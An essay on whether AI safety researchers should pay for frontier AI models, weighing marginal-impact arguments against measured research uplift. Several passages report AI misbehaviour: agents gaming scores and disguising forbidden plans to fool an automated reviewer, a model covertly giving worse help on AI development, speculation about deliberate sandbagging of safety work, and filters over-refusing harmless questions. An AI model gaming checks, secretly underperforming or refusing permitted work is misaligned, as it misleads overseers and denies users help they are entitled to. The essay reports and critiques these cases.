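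They also argue that competition keeps slack small, because a producer who regularly sells surplus birds for dog food loses money. Although most farmers keep producing when prices fall, the least profitable ones lose their contracts or leave the industry. An average grower raises 329,000 chickens a year, about 900 a day. If the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay one grower's shipment by a day, a shopper has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

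Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, make the argument more precise. They accept Budolfson's point that the chance isn't exactly 1/N, but argue that uncertainty usually brings the expected effect close to the average. Their reasoning amounts to this formula:

expected effect of one more purchase = sum over all n of P(n) × [f(n + 1) − f(n)].

Here P(n) is the probability of n other purchases, and f(n) is the expected production if they occur. Production may rise in large, irregular steps. But if a buyer is uncertain about n over a wide enough range, the formula averages over those steps, and the buyer's expected effect is close to the average effect per purchase.

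For chicken, they use an economic estimate that a million extra purchases lead to only about 760,000 extra birds, because higher demand raises the price and puts off some other buyers. They also assume that a well-informed shopper could predict the year's American consumption of about 9.6 billion chickens to within 20 million. On those assumptions, buying one chicken leads to at least 0.68 extra birds in expectation.

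Noise doesn't support Budolfson's conclusion either. If only one signal in ten gets from the shop to the farm, a million purchases lose nine-tenths of their expected effect, just as one purchase does. Large changes in demand do reach the farms, so noise can't remove nearly all of one purchase's expected effect.

The argument fails for people who know enough about other buyers' behaviour, as Richard's customers do, but they need to know a great deal. Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that sells about 20 million chicken sandwiches a month. Its monthly sales have stayed within a band of 100,000 for ten years, so its order of a million chickens has never changed. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches there still raises the chain's expected order by more than 0.08 of a chicken. A record of 120 months is too short to rule out a change next month.

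### How selling AI differs from selling chicken

Budolfson argues that buying a chicken doesn't increase the farm's revenue, because the businesses between the buyer and the farm absorb the purchase. A subscription fee usually goes directly to the AI company, perhaps less an app store's commission, so any buffer must lie between the company's revenue and its research budget.

Supply also works differently. A shop stocks chickens before anyone buys them, whereas a model writes an answer only when someone asks, and idle chips can run experiments instead. The closest equivalent to Richard's spare T-shirts is Anthropic's cash, which totaled $131 billion before its share offering. McMullen and Halteman point out that a chicken left in stock today can reduce a later order. Similarly, because cash doesn't spoil, a dollar that Anthropic doesn't spend this year is available next year, unless it ends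 up benefiting shareholders instead.

Training runs are more like Richard's printing, because a company can't train a slightly larger frontier model for each new customer. Suppose a company will start an extra $5 billion training run if next year's revenue reaches $50 billion. Its revenue forecast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3 billion. The table shows what a $240 subscription adds.

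| Forecast revenue | Chance that $240 decides whether the run happens | Expected addition to training |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1 in 31 million | $160 |
| $53 billion | 1 in 52 million | $97 |
| $56 billion | 1 in 230 million | $22 |
| $59 billion | 1 in 2.8 billion | $1.80 |

The run costs 10 cents for each dollar of the $50 billion in revenue, or $24 for this subscriber. Someone who knew the forecast could therefore have more than six times the average effect, or less than a tenth of it.

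Research budgets are probably less lumpy than this, since most research computing goes to experiments that a company can expand or cut gradually. Outsiders also know very little about where the thresholds are. Published counts of ChatGPT's paying customers in 2026 range from about 50 million to about 100 million. Given this uncertainty, the average is a sensible estimate for an ordinary subscriber to use, though the company's finance staff could make a better one.

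Another argument from Isaacs and colleagues works less well for AI. They note that a million extra chickens in a week would mean fewer than three per American supermarket, so it's hard to see why one purchase should matter much less than another. A million extra ChatGPT subscriptions would all go to one company, which may be in a very different position when it gets the last one than when it got the first.

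A chip shortage can also cancel out the effect of one customer leaving. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply. If one customer leaves and another immediately buys the freed capacity at the same price, revenue doesn't change. But the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that this kind of reasoning usually applies to groups too. If a million customers would have to leave before unmet demand ran out, the 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claim would also achieve nothing. People who justify their own subscription this way should therefore expect little from a boycott of that size.

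Rounded revenue figures create another threshold. In 2023 a LessWrong user wondered whether an extra $60 a quarter might push OpenAI's revenue past a rounding point and lead someone there to work slightly harder on capabilities. If investors see annual revenue rounded to the nearest billion, a subscription of $240 a year has about a 1 in 4 million chance of raising the figure they see by $1 billion, so the expected change is still $240.

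Investors who look at growth treat old and new customers differently. If revenue rises from $100 to $120, growth is 20%. A new customer who adds $1 raises growth to 21%, while a customer who pays $1 in both years lowers it to 19.8%, because the starting revenue is also $1 higher. A customer therefore raises the growth rate once by joining and lowers it once by leaving, but continuing to pay adds only to revenue. A chicken farmer has no similar reason to base production on whether the same sales come from new or old customers.

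### When the effect is only on timing

Budolfson also argues that one car trip makes essentially no difference to climate change, because even if it pushes the atmosphere past a dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later. Some philosophers reply that in a chaotic atmosphere even that moment could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky, who discusses the argument in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, answers that the change is as likely to make the storm milder as worse.

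A subscription seems open to the same objection, since the average estimate was that it brings Anthropic's research spending forward by about seven hundredths of a second. But if safety researchers need to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence, an earlier arrival makes success less likely. Suppose that superintelligence also arrives seven hundredths of a second sooner, which is a generous assumption about one company's spending. Suppose too that it could come at any time from ten years before alignment is solved to ten years after, with every moment equally likely. The chance that the subscription changes which comes first is

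0.07 seconds ÷ 20 years ≈ 1 in 9 billion.

With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is about 0.9 lives. The assumptions are invented, but the calculation shows why an effect on timing can matter even if everything the subscriber pays for would have happened anyway.

Nefsky grants an exception for the climate too. If emissions peaked just as they reached a threshold, the world might not have crossed it without one extra trip. An international halt to scaling could create a similar exception for AI, because a model that a company had not finished by then might never exist.

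### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether an act makes a difference. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), she observes that many people vote to help their candidate win without thinking their vote will decide the election. She thinks their votes do help, because an act can make progress towards an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

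But not every contribution helps. Asker illustrates this with people bailing water out of a sinking ship that has infallible automatic pumps. If the passengers remove enough water in time, each bucketful is part of what saves the ship. It is also superfluous, since the pumps would have saved the ship anyway. On Nefsky's account, refusing to subscribe can help slow scaling if two things are possible when the person refuses:

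1. Scaling fails to slow, at least partly because too few people refuse.
2. Scaling slows, at least partly because enough people refuse.

If investors would replace any amount of lost revenue, they are like the pumps, except that they keep scaling going. No number of refusals could then slow scaling, so refusing wouldn't help. Nefsky's account therefore still depends on whether the companies need customers. But the question is about customers as a whole, and Anthropic's finances suggest that losing enough of them would matter.

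Nefsky's account also changes what people owe. In her example, Ms. Lavish drives an SUV for fun most Sundays, while Ms. Green hardly ever drives but occasionally goes hiking in the woods. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, anyone judging them by expected harm must permit both or condemn both. Nefsky finds either verdict implausible. She thinks people have an imperfect duty to hold back often enough, but not every time. A researcher who uses Claude for safety work and cancels a second subscription kept for amusement might satisfy such a duty, though it is hard to say how much restraint is enough.

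Asker argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nefsky criticises expected-value views because the reasons they give may be too weak to outweigh a minor pleasure or convenience, and Asker thinks reasons based on helping can be just as weak. This is a serious problem for subscriptions, because even if refusing to pay helps slow scaling, a researcher still has to weigh that against work that may also help prevent a catastrophe.

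### Counting everyone who might ever live

The LessWrong user who worried about rounding also suggested that the size of the stakes could settle the matter, and proposed multiplying the added risk of extinction by the number of people who might ever exist. Suppose the extra $60 a quarter raises the risk by one in ten billion. If 10 million billion people might ever exist, the expected loss from the subscription is a million lives, which far outweighs any convenience.

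As in Nanda's ratio argument, the good that a safety researcher does with the model is multiplied by the same number of lives as the harm. If the subscription lets the researcher reduce the risk by two in ten billion, it saves two million lives and loses one million, so the decision still depends on the two small probabilities.

Someone who uses ChatGPT only for fun has no such benefit to weigh against the harm, so the argument does seem to forbid subscribing. But it also forbids much more. If an hour of volunteering for a safety group reduced the risk by one in a trillion, then by the same reasoning each hour spent watching television instead would lose 10,000 lives. People who don't live by that conclusion need another reason to single out their subscription.

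The multiplication also magnifies any doubt about whether paying is harmful at all. Suppose a subscription has a 51% chance of adding one in ten billion to the risk and a 49% chance of reducing it by the same amount, perhaps by strengthening a more careful company. Subscribing then causes an expected loss of 20,000 lives. If the percentages are swapped, it saves an expected 20,000, and nobody can estimate them precisely enough to know which case applies.

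The number of future people is just as uncertain. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* disputes the usual calculations, partly because humanity will continue to face other risks. If every later century carries a 10% chance of extinction, humanity can expect to survive only about nine more centuries. At 10 billion births a century, that makes 90 billion future people, and the expected loss from the subscription is nine lives instead of a million.

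Philosophers have a more general worry about decisions based on tiny probabilities of vast stakes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger says he has magical powers and will use them to help an enormous number of people if you hand over your wallet. However little you believe him, he can name a number of people large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Someone who always decides by multiplying an outcome's probability by its value can therefore be persuaded to do almost anything.

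Worrying about the effect of one subscription is less suspicious than accepting the mugger's offer, because people who fear AI don't consider extinction itself improbable. Many put the probability at 10% or more, though one customer changes it only by a tiny amount, just as one voter has only a tiny chance of deciding a close election.

Another response is to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting". But this faces the same problem as Parfit's reactors. If 100 million subscribers each add one in ten billion to the risk and ignore it, together they add one percentage point. We could instead apply the rule to all subscribers as a group, and then the risk they add would be too large to ignore. But safety researchers who use the models may, as a group, also remove too much risk to ignore.

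## How much the models help safety work

A safety researcher who gives up a frontier model loses only what it adds over the next best tool. Research on how Claude behaves can't be done without Claude, but many other tools can tidy a bibliography.

### The model as subject and as assistant

Safety researchers study models and also use them as assistants. Studying a model can mean measuring what it can do (evaluation), trying to make it misbehave (red-teaming), or looking inside the network to see how it produces its answers (interpretability). As assistants, models write code, search the literature, draft text or run experiments.

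Many projects use a different model for each role. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to repair faulty models, mostly small open-weight ones such as Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Small models train quickly, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Their best repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that small models can substitute for somewhat bigger ones.

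The team also tested the approach on a model close to the frontier by having Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the repaired version scored 65% on a test of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters or sell its unfinished versions.

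For the same reason, no subscription lets an outsider do interpretability research on Claude's own network. That work needs open-weight models unless the researcher joins or works with a frontier company. Older and open-weight models are also enough for developing a new method, repeating a published experiment or learning the field.

Researchers who study how the newest systems behave can't do their work without frontier models. That gives them the simplest justification for paying for access, even though their API bills may be large.

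### Trials with programmers

A model used as an assistant helps only if it saves time or improves the work. The best-known test is a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

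The tools have changed a great deal since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
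| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks both probably understate how much AI helped. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One developer finished none of their assigned no-AI tasks. Some ran agents in the background while they did other work, which made their hours hard to count.

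Someone who reanalyzed METR's data estimated a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks the developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they are poor judges of how much.

The trials may also be a poor guide to safety research. The developers were maintaining projects they already knew well, while a safety researcher often writes new code for a single experiment, sometimes with an unfamiliar library. A model's broad but shallow knowledge is probably more useful for that kind of work.

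### What researchers report

In a survey, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster and how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The two can differ a lot. An agent might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needs one, the researcher has gained much less than a week. The median reported gain was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

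METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their answers are the closest thing we have to a measure of uplift among safety researchers. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, but says they may have overcorrected or their work may give AI less to do. At the other extreme, seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

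The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone who earns $10,000 a month, that would be $2,900, or 145 times the price of a $20 subscription. METR considers this weak evidence because it used Claude to estimate salaries, and some respondents offered more than their estimated salary.

Nobody appears to have measured uplift among policy researchers. A model by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, suggests why theirs might be smaller. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. He assumed that research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, with each input weighted by the time it used to take. If AI helps only with code, the gain in total output is

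U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Someone who spent half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code gets 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research done. If coding took only a tenth of the person's time, as it might for a policy researcher, the same increase gives 8^0.1, or about 1.2 times.

The formula leaves out any help with reading and writing, so it probably understates what a policy researcher gains. It overstates the gain from coding if AI makes code longer without making it do more. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Kwa corrects for this and gets an uplift of around 2 at Anthropic, though his central guess is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and Claude had checked his calculations but no second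 person had.

Theoretical work on alignment may benefit least. In 2024 an alignment theorist who found chatbots useful for programming got only "garbage" from them on technical safety questions. The contrast was puzzling because both tasks turn an idea in ordinary language into something formal, either a program or a set of axioms. One reader suggested that the models had been trained on too little writing about alignment. Another found this plausible for conceptual work, but replied that many people in safety also do a lot of ordinary machine learning and mathematics.

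### When agents do the research

Recent agents can do whole projects, but how well they do depends heavily on the kind of question. The automated alignment researchers built on Opus 4.8 had a clear target, because public tests already existed for each fault and a better score meant a better repair. Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents outscored the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

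*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns against treating this comparison as a direct contest, since only the agents could revise their ideas. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so some of their lead was luck. The paper proposes that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

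Cost is a strong argument for that arrangement. Each agent used about $4 of API access an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore used about $960 of API access, less than one person's pay of $1,200 for an eight-hour day, though the agents also needed processors to train on.

Agents did much worse without a score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent built on Opus 4.8. One question, from Britain's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and its own processors.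 The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without trouble, repairing faulty rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

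The agents lacked judgement. The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up when the tests failed, and ended with weak negative results. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to the text when they should have changed the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

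Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had done the work. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues tried it on one of the questions. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

For now, agents seem most useful to safety researchers who already know what they want to measure. Researchers often know this in practical work, such as reducing flattery or making models more resistant to tricks that bypass their safeguards. They know it much less often in work on superintelligence, where a central difficulty is that nobody knows how to test whether a system more capable than people shares their aims.

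### Where models mislead researchers

A model can also make research worse if the researcher trusts it too much. The theorist who tried chatbots in 2024 complained that they enthusiastically agreed with everything and repeated the theorist's points back. When asked for papers on a narrow topic, they usually made up references that were plausible enough to need checking. Newer models may do this less, but someone who works alone on an unusual idea will still find it hard to notice empty agreement.

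The two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made a related mistake. They could consult several AI reviewing tools, and both gave too much weight to one that was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. One agent also tried a few signals inside a model, found none useful, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one grader called "a huge leap". But the agents did not hide or misreport their results, and they gave up attractive claims when their own experiments contradicted them.

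Some of the automated alignment researchers cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of the flagged attempts became the reported method for any fault. The count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

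Carlsmith examines the more serious danger that a model with its own aims could deliberately do worse work on safety than on capabilities. Researchers would struggle to tell this from ordinary incompetence, especially on questions with no agreed test. These studies show no sign of it, but the possibility is a reason to keep people involved in the parts of safety work that are hardest to check.

### What a frontier model adds over an open one

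None of this evidence directly measures what a researcher would lose by switching to an open-weight model. The trials and surveys compare AI with no AI, and the studies of agents mostly used the strongest models available.

In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 as it would have been without AI, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. By these estimates, switching from year-old tools to current ones in March 2026 would have raised the value of a person's work by roughly 54% (2 ÷ 1.3 − 1). If progress was steady over the year, switching from six-month-old tools would have raised it by about 24%.

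Those gaps roughly match how far the best-known open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones.

The resulting range of 24% to 54% is probably too high. People tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them, and some of the improvement came from better software around the models and from users' growing experience, both of which would also help someone using an open-weight model. But even a tenth of the lower figure, 2.4%, would match the uplift that a $240 subscription needed in the earlier example if a year of all safety work removes only 0.1% of the expected harm. A $50,000 API bill is harder to defend on these grounds, because it needed an uplift of 50% even if a year of all safety work removed 1% of the expected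 harm.

The gap may also grow. Some developers train their models on answers collected from a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that overseas companies have used networks of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude this way, and that new defences have cut this collection by roughly 90% to 99%. Anthropic says Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, copied American models' cyber skills.

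Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account and calls its evidence on the defences early. If the account is right, open-weight models could fall further behind, and researchers would give up more by relying on them. Some open-weight users would also be benefiting from the training of frontier models without paying for it.

### Whether capabilities researchers gain more

The same assistants help people build more powerful models. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code counts code from everyone there, including those training the next Claude. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document describing the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this. Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing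 share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without assistance. AI models estimated those times, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's.

If AI sped up safety work and capabilities work equally, it would not change which finished first. Suppose alignment needs six more years of work and superintelligence needs five. Doubling the speed of both would reduce this to three years and two and a half, so superintelligence would still come first. But the speedup would leave less time for work that AI can't accelerate. If an international treaty takes four years to negotiate, it would arrive a year before superintelligence without the speedup, but a year and a half after it with the speedup.

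The speedup might be unequal because capabilities research relies so heavily on computing. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that the overall speed of AI research is roughly

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, the research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. This may be why AI was still well short of doubling Anthropic's overall pace of progress, as the company reported in April. Safety work that needs less computing would gain more. If the exponent for researchers were 0.8, a number chosen here for illustration, the same tools would make that work about 2.3 times as fast.

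But the frontier companies are also buying more chips. Kwa puts this growth in computing at threefold a year, which by this formula speeds up research by another 1.6 times each year. After a year, capabilities research would be going about 2.9 times as fast, while research at a safety group with a fixed computing budget would still be going 2.3 times as fast.

Capabilities researchers may also have more problems that agents are good at than safety researchers do, because it is easy to check whether a model has become faster or scores higher on a programming test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* raises the worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because it is harder to check, since serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier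 development consists of trying to raise a known score and how much needs the kind of judgement that their agents lacked.

Forethought argues that speeding up a protective use of AI even slightly could matter a great deal if it then arrives before the danger it protects against. Safety researchers could collect examples of good research for models to learn from, design tests of how well models do safety work, and persuade the people who control computing power to use more of it for safety. A group can do most of this without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous use usually takes a consensus. Forethought expects that these efforts could bring commercially attractive tools forward by only weeks or months, but might bring neglected ones forward by years.

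The theorist who complained about chatbots in 2024 proposed that companies make their models more useful for safety research than for capabilities research, and treat this as a safety measure. Engineers would work alongside safety researchers and train the models on the researchers' detailed corrections. A reader worried that a model designed to be a good collaborator would multiply everyone's efforts equally, which would do harm overall because more people work on capabilities. The theorist shared this worry, so wanted the training to focus on safety researchers' needs.

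Managers at the frontier companies decide which work the models help with. Mathur reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Claude is also helping the company write more secure software. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the filters that block requests about biological weapons. By the company's own assessment, the system now does at least as well as the hundreds of people who took part in its public reward programme. These are real safety uses, but Anthropic could later move the same staff and computing back to capabilities work.

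How much the models help safety work compared with capabilities work matters most to someone deciding whether companies should build them, or whether to advertise them. It matters less to a safety researcher deciding whether to use one, because capabilities researchers will keep using them either way.

### What the companies forbid

The companies also limit what researchers may do with their models. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Most safety work clearly falls outside this rule, such as repairing a tiny open-weight model to study deception. But safety researchers also train models and sometimes want to use Claude's answers as training data, so some projects come closer to breaking the rule.

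In June 2026 Anthropic went further than its terms when it disclosed, in a document released with Claude Fable 5, that the model would secretly give worse help with some kinds of AI development. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists systems for the first and largest stage of training, systems for training across many machines, and chip design. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development, and it didn't want to help those most willing to break its terms.

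*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers, including some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected fiercely. Many were angrier about the secrecy than about the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science" and "anti-safety".

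Secret limits are particularly bad for people who study models. A researcher testing how well Fable 5 could automate AI research might have asked it to help build a training system, recorded a low score, and concluded that the model was less dangerous than it was. A researcher using it as an assistant might have blamed the idea for a failed experiment when the cause was deliberately poor code.

Anthropic apologised within about a day. It explained that a visible limit takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests (Willison, 2026). Under the new policy, Fable 5 notifies users when it passes a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that the restriction itself stayed. Anthropic also warned that the visible version might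 flag more harmless requests while the company refined it.

Like the theorist's proposal, the limit makes a public model less useful for capabilities work. But Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic can still use its best model for frontier research. The policy therefore slows Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic itself.

Other filters affect researchers who work on biological threats. Anthropic switches requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and it acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. It plans to give trusted biologists fuller access. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" set off the filter at first, but soon no longer did.

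Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That average covers all users, and people who study weapons, hacking or the training of AI presumably meet the filters far more often. They may not get all the help they pay for, but they usually lose the difference between the newest model and a slightly older one, which is much less than they would lose by giving up frontier models.

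### Free access for researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free API credits. OpenAI's offered up to $1,000 in 2025, and Anthropic's was for work on safety and alignment. A $1,000 grant would cover a year of chat for most people, but only a third of the API budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents.

The objection to funding a frontier company doesn't apply to researchers who use free credits, since the company bears the cost. The credits may still help the company in other ways, for instance if the research makes its models more reliable or the researcher later becomes a paying customer. The company also chooses who receives them, which is awkward for anyone whose findings might embarrass it.

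Working with a company gives researchers access they can't buy. The lead researcher on the automated alignment project belonged to the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the project's researchers could test their methods on an unfinished version of Claude. That kind of access requires a much closer tie to a frontier company than a $20 subscription does.
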